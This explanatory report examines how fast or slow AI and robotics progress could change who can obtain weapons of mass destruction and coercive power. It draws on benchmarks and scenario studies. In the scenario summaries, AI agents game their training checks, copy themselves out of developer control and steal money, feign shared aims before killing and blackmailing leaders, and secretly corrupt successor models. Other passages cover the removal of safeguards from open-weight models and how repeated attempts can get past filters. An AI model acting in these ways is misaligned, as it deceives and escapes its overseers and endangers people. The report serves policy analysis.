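# How the speed of AI and robotics progress affects who can obtain weapons of mass destruction and coercive state power

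## Slow and fast progress, and what weapons and coercion require

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Coercive state power is a government's ability to make people comply through surveillance, policing and armed force. Both have usually required large organisations. A nuclear programme needs thousands of specialists and a good deal of heavy industry, and a government that controls its population by force needs obedient informers, police officers, soldiers and clerks. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could reduce the number of people needed. Non-state actors, such as terrorist organisations, insurgencies and lone attackers, might then obtain weapons that only states have been able to build, and rulers might need the cooperation of fewer people to repress the rest.

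How far either change goes depends partly on how fast the technology improves. On the slow path, each further unit of computing power, data and research yields less than the one before, so AI improves in small steps and remains a tool that people direct. On the rapid path, breakthroughs compress years of progress into months. The most important breakthrough would be AI that automates AI research, because each improvement in AI would then speed up the next. Published scenarios cover much of the range between these two extremes.

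Whether progress is slow or fast depends on what drives it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, names four inputs that reinforce each other: more computing power, more efficient algorithms and use of data, rising investment, and new training methods that draw on earlier AI systems. By its figures, the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, for a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold a year. Progress could level off if any one input stopped improving, and some observers think the supply of good data already limits it.

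### Level, rate and lag

People often conflate three quantities when they argue about "fast AI". The level of capability is what the best systems (the frontier) can do at a given time. The rate is how quickly that level rises. The diffusion lag is how long a frontier capability takes to become widely available.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many standard AI tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and the company's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 a year later. A developer exactly one year behind OpenAI in April 2026 would therefore have been about 15 points behind. If progress were twice as fast and the lag were still a year, the gap would be about 30 points.

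So more changes during a fixed lag when progress is faster. If a government needs a year to write and enforce a rule, then on the rapid path at least twice as much will have changed by the time the rule takes effect. The lag can also change with the rate of progress. It can end abruptly when someone releases an open-weight model, because anyone can then download and run its trained parameters, and nobody can withdraw access.

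The level of AI capability matters whether progress is slow or fast. If AI at some level gives real help to a person who wants a weapon, slow progress offers no protection once AI has passed that level, and the capability keeps spreading even if the most advanced AI stops improving. Slow progress does give people time to prepare for the next level.

### What weapons and coercion demand

AI by itself can answer questions, plan, search and analyse, while robots can do physical work. The requirements below therefore divide roughly into informational ones, which AI affects first, and physical ones, which need robots or people.

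| Purpose | Requirement | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMD | Knowledge | The science and engineering, and the judgement to apply them | Informational |
| WMD | Hands-on skill | Tacit knowledge: practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey | Physical, though advice can help a learner |
| WMD | Materials | Nuclear, radioactive, chemical or biological | Physical |
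| WMD | Equipment | Laboratories, plants and instruments | Physical |
| WMD | Delivery | Getting the weapon to its target | Physical, with some planning |
| WMD | Secrecy | Keeping the effort from police, inspectors and intelligence services | Mixed: depends on information, visible activity and the number of people involved |
| Coercion | Information about people | Who they are, where they go, what they say and whom they know | Informational |
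| Coercion | Force | Police, soldiers, weapons, prisons | Physical |
| Coercion | Obedient personnel | People willing to carry out orders | Mixed: desk work is informational, street work physical |
| Coercion | Money | Wages, equipment, rewards for loyalty | Neither, but it pays for both |

The two sets of requirements work differently. A would-be weapon-maker has to meet every requirement on the WMD list, so help with one, such as technical advice, achieves little while another, such as nuclear material, remains out of reach. The hardest requirement also differs by weapon type, so a single answer to "does AI make WMD easier?" will be wrong for some of them.

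A state can substitute one resource for another more easily in coercion than in building weapons. A government with better information about its people can manage with fewer officers because it knows where to send them, and one with more money can buy loyalty it would not otherwise have. Software progress alone could therefore strengthen a state's control before it has robots to police the streets, but the state would still need people willing to use force when information and fear are not enough.

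Software and robotics affect different parts of the table and may not advance at the same pace, so "slow" and "fast" have to be defined separately for each.

| Software | Robotics | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Experts and officials work somewhat faster; weapons still need skilled hands, and rulers still need large forces |
| Fast | Slow | Expert advice and the monitoring of whole populations become cheap; materials, manual skill and willing police remain the limits |
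| Slow | Fast | Capable machines do much of the manual, guard and patrol work, but people must still plan it and supervise closely |
| Fast | Fast | Machines supply both the thinking and the labour; control over materials, and over the machines themselves, becomes the main limit |

The evidence up to autumn 2026 fits the second row best, though there is real disagreement about how fast software is progressing.

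### The measured pace of software

Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that kind of training gained 6 a year. A separate Epoch analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. The two-year trend is much more reliable than single steps on the index, which deserve little weight. For example, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, but its 90% confidence interval, 159.3 to 165.8, overlaps almost entirely with the previous record-holder's.

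The index has risen by roughly the same number of points each year while the inputs have multiplied, which suggests that each equal step requires many times more input than the last. On this reading, diminishing returns have already set in, and growing budgets and better algorithms have made up for them. The reading is loose, because a point on the index need not represent the same amount of progress each time, but it shows how a fall in investment could put AI on the slow path without any scientific obstacle.

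Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of AI capability. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results not used in the fitting. Three of the measures had sped up. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models got five attempts and no outside tools, had not. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a second for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. That looks more like a jump to a faster steady rate than a runaway, but several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data cannot rule out a runaway.

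The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by automated trial and reward. Much of what is on the WMD and coercion lists is hard to check this way, so the headline rate may overstate progress there.

One of the three is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Centre for Future Generations cites figures showing that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. Epoch AI finds that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

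This number gets harder to estimate as models improve, because finding the task length at which a model fails half of the time requires enough tasks that it fails. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on the few longest ones, and tasks that take a person days or weeks are slow and expensive to build and to time. Epoch AI has the same problem, and says the limiting factor in its analysis is the availability of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

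Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that tests a machine can mark favour tidy problems, while real work is messy. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the research tasks AI finishes reliably are far shorter than the charts imply. In the OpenAI data, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. A test by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports his argument. She gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own offices, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

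### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The rapid path depends more on whether AI speeds up AI research than on any benchmark. METR investigated this question inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the making of better AI), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

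Two things weaken the result for outsiders. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the process can run away. The acceleration also shows clearly only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone still allow the argument that there was a single jump and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a later addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for reasoning. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that speedup, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a speedup of about the same size only in late 2025, which may simply be because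 Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

The two explanations predict different trends. A new method that arrives late produces one step up, followed by another straight line. AI labour that feeds back into research should make the line keep getting steeper, including at OpenAI, where the first step happened long ago. Another year or so of data may show which explanation is right, if the companies publish results for their internal models.

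OpenAI's own measurements fall somewhere in between. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring a training run and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. Still, a doubling in seven months is fast, and it makes a return to the slow path in the near future less plausible than Naam's title suggests.

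### What general-purpose robots can do

Robots are an old technology and already numerous. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Most of these repeat fixed motions on a line that engineers have laid out for them. General-purpose robots, often humanoid, are meant to do varied work in places built for people, so they are the kind that could replace a technician or a police officer.

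Humanoid robots in factories now do simple handling reliably but slowly. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings load and unload parts with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, against about 15 for a skilled worker, and they needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They ran for around 1,000 hours in a year, less than a full-time employee works. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success. In Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*, a French reporter timed a robot moving plastic parts into a crate at a car-parts plant near Madrid. It made no mistakes but worked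 at no more than a third of human speed.

A robot with a 98% success rate still fails often. The bearing robots handled about 60 parts an hour, so at that rate they would fail roughly once an hour. A job of 50 successive steps, each with a 98% chance of success, would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time if the errors are independent. Long manual procedures are therefore much further off than single grasps.

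The other weakness is handling variety. BMW's humanoid in South Carolina moved 90,000 sheet-metal parts in a pilot of about 1,250 hours, but Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that it repeated a single operation in a space prepared for it. Such robots slow down or stop when given a different part or one in an unexpected position. Figure, the company that built the BMW machine, later tested its robots on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished 56% of the trials, Market Business News reports, against 9% for a version without the company's data on human behaviour. That is a large gain, but the robots are still far from reliable enough to be left alone in a house.

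There is less progress to report outside factories and trial homes. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites the research firm Counterpoint's finding that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. The robots in research laboratories are presumably mostly objects of study, so their numbers are little evidence of whether they could do a scientist's bench work. Dust, grease and the outdoors remain especially hard for robots, and some delivery robots rely on remote workers to handle such conditions. In *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, Rossiter and Layton (2024) judged that robots' potential to revolutionise warfare was still largely unrealised, and expected states to be by far the most important users. Cheap drones have advanced much further, but they are specialised machines and avoid most of these problems by flying.

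Data is now a bigger obstacle for robotics than cost. The average price of humanoids from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. Language models learned from a vast store of existing text, but people have to collect most of the physical data robots need by wearing sensors, steering machines remotely or putting more robots to work. Simulation is quicker but doesn't capture everything, so a robot that has practised a routine in simulation may fall at an unexpected kerb. The best robot hands match human ones for dexterity but still lack their sense of touch.

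Better software could close part of this gap quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It had not been trained for many of the tasks. Because the robot was simulated, the score leaves out friction, wear and touch.

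No single number expresses how far robots trail software, because the tests differ and many of the results come from the makers or their customers. Forecasts also vary. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in under two years. City News Service reports that humanoids are expected to need at least eight years to take on the more technical jobs in car-making, such as wiring and welding.

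## What scenario studies say about slow and fast futures

Measurements up to autumn 2026 fit fast and fairly steady progress. They cannot rule out a stall or runaway acceleration, and they do not show what people would do with AI in either case. Scenario studies explore that last question through several detailed stories about the future, each based on different assumptions, so that a government can ask how a policy would fare in all of them. For weapons and coercion, the most useful set comes from the Centre for Future Generations, because it covers both slow and rapid progress and describes the resulting attacks, wars and new laws in each story.

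### How the Centre made its scenarios

The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team began with 25 uncertainties that could change a major policy decision, then cut them to nine by dropping those that are mainly causes or consequences of the others. It excluded job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

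The team then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For "powerful open-weight models", the answer is yes if anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. For "automated AI R&D", the answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another question is whether safeguards can prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths.

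Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 sets of answers. Using a technique called morphological analysis, the team discarded the sets it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. About 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The Centre excluded people who worked for AI companies. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a second ending after experts argued that a long standoff was also possible.

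The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how centralised its development is. Progress is fast if automated AI research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off and leaves narrower systems. Development is centralised if one actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Plateau is close to the slow path and Take-off to the rapid path.

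Two of the discarded combinations matter for weapons and state power. The team ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become a top security priority without it. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse is more useful to plan for. The Centre does not call such futures unlikely. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that slow progress prevents a military race or that open-weight models lead to disaster, since the team built both outcomes in when it chose which futures to keep.

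### Plateau and Big AI

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells its scenarios year by year. In Plateau, good training data run short, investors pull back, and agents learn to trick the automatic checks that developers use to train them. Progress levels off by late 2026, but developers keep getting better at shrinking models, so capable AI soon runs on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last, very large training run, and the scenario has two endings, depending on whether the run succeeds.

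In "A Bright Winter", AI progress brings only modest gains. Investment collapses, and most people have time to adapt to the AI that already exists. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves with AI. Nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon, because specialised biological models still cannot accurately simulate particular viral mutations and international protocols have made the biological supply chain more secure. The first reason is a limit of the technology, but the second is a policy that states begin as a voluntary framework in 2025 and have time to finish because progress is slow. The claim concerns AI that designs something new, not AI that helps a person learn laboratory skills.

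In "Decentralised Mayhem" the gamble succeeds, and FrontierAI has an agent that works reliably for longer. Four months later an open-weight developer, OmniAI, releases a model nearly as good. OmniAI withholds the software that turns the model into an agent and builds in protection against harmful retraining. Volunteers quickly write their own version of the software, and by December 2027 a research collective has defeated the protection. Lone attackers now have tools that only professionals had before. Ransomware attacks, though often shallow, are numerous enough to overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

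The United States, the EU and China then ban open publication of models above a certain size, but they cannot recall the models already in circulation. The EU also turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers.

In this ending, one modest advance and a diffusion lag of a few months cause the mayhem, even though progress is otherwise slow. The harm stays digital, and no group obtains a weapon of mass destruction. Hacking has almost none of the physical requirements that such weapons have. Governments gain new police powers because of the attacks, though no ruler set out to acquire them.

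The Big AI scenario falls between the slow and rapid paths. Agents become very useful but still need supervision, and three American companies end up with about 85% of the market for advanced systems. Developers keep their best models closed because they worry about deepfakes and liability. In the ending "Silicon Blackmail", the companies threaten to withdraw services the economy depends on, and the EU and several American states weaken their rules. Elections and civil liberties survive. Because private firms are pressuring governments, without surveillance or force, this is a borderline case of coercive state power. It does show that keeping models closed to prevent misuse can concentrate power in a few companies.

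### Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off

In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's control in 2027 and steals about $140,000. Though the sum is small, the incident leads to summits and joint safety research. In 2029 a safety-minded company concludes that one successful attempt to get past its safeguards could let terrorists make a biological weapon. Its filters catch 95% of such attempts. If the attempts were independent and the company did nothing after catching one, a group that tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The filters would therefore be much more effective if a detected attempt led to a blocked account or a police inquiry.

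The United States and China respond by agreeing to stop companies from releasing more capable models and to ban open-source models above 10²⁷ calculations, but neither stops development at home. This keeps the strongest AI from terrorists and leaves it with companies, armies and intelligence services. In the ending "Unstable Pause", both sides secretly keep building cyber weapons and drones, and some American officials come to believe that further advances could decide a war over Taiwan within two years.

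Arms Race begins with secret state projects on both sides. China steals American models in 2027 and catches up for a time. By mid-2028 drones fly reliably without a network connection, and human commanders in war games approve plans drafted by AI. China proposes a pause in military AI, but the United States refuses because neither side could check whether the other was complying.

In the "Hot War" ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan in 2028. Both sides have largely automated their command structures, so retaliatory strikes launch within seconds, with very little human oversight. The United States sends out thousands of drones from hidden stores, and coordinated swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. China then hits American data centres that support the war. The story stops as Washington warns that it will treat another such strike as a nuclear first strike.

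"Multipolar World" begins with a blockade instead of a landing. China threatens nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI work, and Washington makes concessions. International inspectors move into data centres and chip factories, though nobody can rule out hidden facilities. The EU becomes a third power because it runs much of the inspection.

States hold the weapons in both endings, and terrorists play no part. AI makes the weapons more dangerous mainly by shortening the time in which a person could stop an escalation. The war starts before anyone has the decisive technology. China's leader acts because he expects that superhuman AI would let the United States intercept missiles or disable nuclear arsenals. If leaders reason this way, believing that rapid progress is imminent could be as dangerous as rapid progress itself. Arms Race addresses the spread of nuclear weapons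 only by describing why more states might want them. Russian gains in Ukraine, as American support wanes, revive the debate about whether more European states should have nuclear weapons.

Take-off is the clearest example of the rapid path. In it, AI agents have doubled the pace at which developers improve their algorithms by mid-2026, and the leading American and Chinese companies have almost fully automated their research by the summer of 2028. The Chinese company then publishes two of the three versions of its superintelligent agent as open-weight models. In 2029 a terrorist group removes the safeguards from one of them and uses it to plan a biological attack.

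The group still needs a trained biologist and a gap in laboratory oversight. Intelligence services, which have strong AI of their own, pick up warning signs. The terrorists release the virus at an airport, but the government cancels flights and imposes a lockdown, and only a few travellers die. Afterwards governments tighten laboratory controls, monitor wastewater, speed up vaccine development with AI and require disinfecting lamps in public buildings.

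This is the only attack with a weapon of mass destruction by a non-state actor in any of the ten endings, and it depends on open-weight developers staying near the frontier. In its own background analysis, the Centre for Future Generations judges that less likely when progress is fast, because closed companies pull ahead and governments step in. The team revised Take-off late in the project, after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had released strong open-weight models. Those releases make the assumption more believable than it looked in 2024, but it remains doubtful.

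By the end of 2029, China and the United States have factories that each make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, as well as military machines. In "The Cognitive Revolution", AI systems keep the peace by calming public debate and filling people's time with entertainment, and many citizens drift away from politics. In "Loss of Control", AI systems that had only pretended to share human aims kill dozens of leaders with bird-sized drones in 2032 and install or blackmail the rest. Their successor watches everyone and puts down resistance easily, so coercion no longer requires any people to obey orders.

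### How other studies cut up the same question

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a more cautious approach. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, describe what AI might be able to do and leave the consequences for others to analyse. They rate nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale of one to five, and describe four broad outcomes:

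- **Progress stalls.** AI does many tasks that take a person hours, but it makes unreliable mistakes and needs a lot of human help.
- **Progress slows.** AI does clearly defined tasks that take hours or days, and people review the important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, within bounds that people set.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at thinking tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

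Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not rule out any of the four scenarios. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of AI's risks by a large international group of experts, is partly based on the same scenarios, since the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* lists them among its inputs.

AI 2027, a scenario from the non-profit AI Futures Project, has attracted the most attention. It describes rapid progress throughout, with each generation of AI helping to build and train the next. Early signs of deception go uncorrected, and the fourth model in the series secretly makes the fifth even less faithful to human aims. By the end, AI acts independently of its makers.

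Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, calls this scenario more realistic than those that depend on one sudden leap, because the danger builds up inside ordinary companies and security agencies. But its author thinks the outcome is less likely than he once might have, because current models fail by misreading or overdoing a task and do not pursue hidden goals. He expects warning signs if that changes.

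*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is mainly about who would gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It sets out eight scenarios, three of which are described in a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025). In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals grow stronger, above all China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI.

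Other RAND work studies such situations through exercises and game theory. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face an AI crisis and advise a mock National Security Advisor. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. When the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, cooperating to limit that spread can become worthwhile for the rivals. This offers some support for the bargain in Diplomacy, though the result depends on the payoffs Root assigns.

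Researchers disagree about whether speed is destabilising. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could enhance strategic stability. In Arms Race, Özcan and colleagues describe speed as destabilising, largely because secrecy makes each side fear what it cannot see. The effect of speed may therefore depend on how much rivals can observe of each other's progress.

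| Study | What it varies | Weapons in non-state hands | Controls | Police and armies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of progress; how concentrated development is | Mass hacking in a slow future; a mostly failed biological attack in a rapid one | Limits on open models, after mass hacking or a warning about biological misuse | Automated command and drone war; total surveillance by AI in the worst ending |
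| Hobbs and colleagues | What AI can do by 2030, with robotics scored separately | Outside the paper's subject | Outside the paper's subject | Not treated directly, but robots mostly still lag people even in the fastest case |
| AI 2027 | A single rapid path | The main danger is the AI itself | Human oversight fails as each model helps to build the next | Security agencies come to rely on AI that is not loyal to them |
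| RAND (Pavel and colleagues; Root) | How centralised AGI development is, and which countries gain | A risk that rivals share | Shared risk can support cooperation; one scenario ends in a worldwide halt | The balance of power between states |
| Windows on Theory | Which of several failures occurs | Information limits biological weapons less than it used to; materials and manufacture still limit the others | Refusals by AI models buy time for better detection and screening | AI officials who would never leak or resign; a possible first strike |

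Despite their different methods, the studies all treat both a plateau and a take-off as plausible. This agreement is closer to one shared opinion than to several separate findings, because the studies are not independent. The Centre for Future Generations took advice from two members of the AI Futures Project, from researchers at RAND and Epoch AI, and from Hobbs and Docherty, who went on to write the OECD paper. The OECD scenarios then fed into the International AI Safety Report.

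### Which assumptions have already aged

Plateau assumed that agents would keep failing at long, many-step tasks and that progress would have levelled off by late 2026. Neither has happened. Epoch AI's index has kept climbing, and OpenAI's agents finish a growing share of research tasks that take a person several hours. Other parts of the scenario have been more accurate. Özcan and colleagues expected AI to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with messier work, and Naam and Hong's results suggest the same.

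Progress could still stall, but at a higher level of capability than Plateau assumed. The limits of AI would then protect people less than they do in "A Bright Winter", and safety would depend more on the other protection in that ending, a secure biological supply chain.

The OECD's stalling scenario has also become outdated quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and described a plateau at roughly that level. The most capable AI systems have since advanced well past it, so the scenario now makes sense only with a later starting point.

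Among the fast scenarios, the evidence does not yet favour Big AI or Take-off over the other. AI makes research about 50% faster by early 2026 in Big AI and by mid-2026 in Take-off, and METR's estimate for Anthropic has a range wide enough to fit both. The scenarios diverge in 2027, when AI in Take-off drives research at triple the earlier pace while the companies in Big AI turn towards products and profit. The companies' internal measurements over the coming year would be a fair test between the two.

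Robotics is the largest gap in these scenarios. None of the uncertainties the Centre lists concerns robots, so in its scenarios robots arrive as a by-product of better software. Take-off, by Özcan and colleagues, explicitly assumes that software has been the only thing holding robots back. The record so far supports this only in part, because robots also lack a sense of touch and enough physical training data.

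Hobbs and colleagues score robotics separately. They add a "Simple Robots" variant to the scenario in which progress slows and a "Digital-Only AI" variant to the one in which it continues. Even in their scenario where progress accelerates, robots in 2030 can handle complex work in changing surroundings but mostly remain behind people, except in roles they were built for. If that is right, a government would still need human police, and a weapon-maker would still need skilled manual labor, for some years after AI had overtaken people at thinking. The robot factories in Take-off look like one of its weaker assumptions.

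### Why a scenario is not a forecast

The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which used a method similar to the Centre's, states that scenarios are not predictions. Neither the Centre nor the OECD team attaches probabilities to its scenarios. A reader therefore cannot count how many of ten endings include a war or a biological attack and treat that share as a probability. The authors chose endings that differ from one another and are useful for planning, so they may have left out a dull but likely future.

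Detail also misleads because it makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. The attack in Take-off requires a near-frontier open-weight model, a group that wants mass casualties, a member with the right training, a gap in laboratory oversight and a warning that comes just in time. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would occur together about 3% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and a similar attack could happen in other ways, so the overall chance of such an attack could be higher than the chance of this particular story.

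The Centre derived its charts of computing power and research automation from the scenario stories, so the charts are not evidence for those stories. The charts also do not always match the stories. In the Take-off story, the computing power for the largest training runs grows more than fivefold a year, but the Centre's calculation for the same scenario starts with a growth factor of 3.5 and lowers it each year.

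Scenarios can show how one measure, such as biosecurity, would work under different conditions. In Plateau, countries begin to cooperate on biosecurity in 2025, and the protection is in place before anyone tries an attack. In Take-off, an international effort begins only in 2028, a year before the attack, and the strictest measures come afterwards. Better laboratory oversight, outbreak detection and vaccines help in both scenarios, so a government can justify them without knowing which path it is on, though delay does much more harm on the rapid path.

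Other measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. Windows on Theory calls this the tension between control and distribution. Restricting the best models keeps them from terrorists but also concentrates them among a few officials and companies. Distributing them widely gives courts, journalists and citizens tools to check their government, but it gives the same tools to people who want to do harm.

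The essay's author thinks a bad outcome would most likely come from several moderate failures that feed each other. In his example, the public blames AI for job losses and turns against it. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and reserves new models for security agencies and the AI companies' own research. China moves its own work into secrecy. Eventually one side believes that its AI and robots have given it a temporary lead, and it is tempted to strike first.

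In that sequence, a limited attack by a non-state actor leads to a concentration of state power, which makes war between states more likely. The Centre's method is poorly suited to finding such chains because it sorts futures by which conditions hold more than by the order in which they arise. Planners who want to know when to act can learn more from exercises like RAND's, where participants must make decisions during a crisis. Planners also have reason not to wait for a clear signal. Mitre and Predd argue in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that nobody may be able to tell when AI has crossed the threshold to AGI, and that its effects on armies and economies will not depend on the label.

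## How long a capability stays with its first developers

The open-weight developer in the "Decentralised Mayhem" scenario is four months behind the leader, which is close to the real lag researchers measure. The lag determines how much time governments have to prepare for misuse, and how long a few companies, and the states with power over them, have a capability to themselves.

### From a frontier laboratory to a home computer

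A new capability usually appears first in a model that a large company has trained at great expense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after many people, possibly including malicious ones, have used the model. At this stage the model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can still filter customers' requests, ban users or withdraw the model.

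Rival companies are the next to obtain a capability. They may hire the first developer's staff, benefit from leaks or have the same ideas independently. Publications help them less than they used to. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Competitors, states or major terrorist groups may also try to steal a model's trained parameters.

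Open-weight models follow. Their users do not have to pay for training, and anyone who runs such a model can strip out its safeguards.

In the last stage, the capability runs on cheap hardware. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. People can rent larger machines before then, so the ability to run a model at home affects oversight more than access. A cloud provider can check its customers and shut down harmful use, but nobody can do that for a computer in someone's house.

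Some capabilities skip the early stages. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Specialised models like this may first appear at a university or small company, where a government watching only the largest developers would miss them.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

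Pilz and colleagues explain the spread with a model in which a developer invests *i* dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well an AI model trained with those calculations performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). The performance that a given investment buys is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys better performance each year.

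As a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper, more people can afford it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), which helps the developers with the largest budgets too. A capability that only the largest company can reach today may later be within reach of a mid-sized company, and then of an individual, but by then the largest company will have better capabilities.

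The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, the leaders have been spending more and keeping their best methods secret, and both widen their lead. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Open-weight releases narrow the lead because they let others skip the investment entirely.

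The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now hardly improves them, while matching the best keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues expect rapidly diminishing returns to have a similar effect. The exception is direct competition, such as automated trading, where being slightly better than an opponent can be very valuable.

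### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Estimates depend on what researchers hold fixed and which costs they count. Pilz and colleagues cite several estimates for training. The author calculated the last column.

| Fixed level of performance | Period | Fall | Equivalent improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy, cost in dollars | 2017–2021 | From over $1,000 to $5 | About 3.8-fold |
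| GPT-3, cost in dollars, as claimed by the company Mosaic | 2020–2022 | To a tenth | About 3.2-fold |
| AlexNet, an early image classifier, number of calculations | 2012–2019 | By 97.7% | About 1.7-fold |
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy, number of calculations | 2012–2022 | Halved every nine months | About 2.5-fold |

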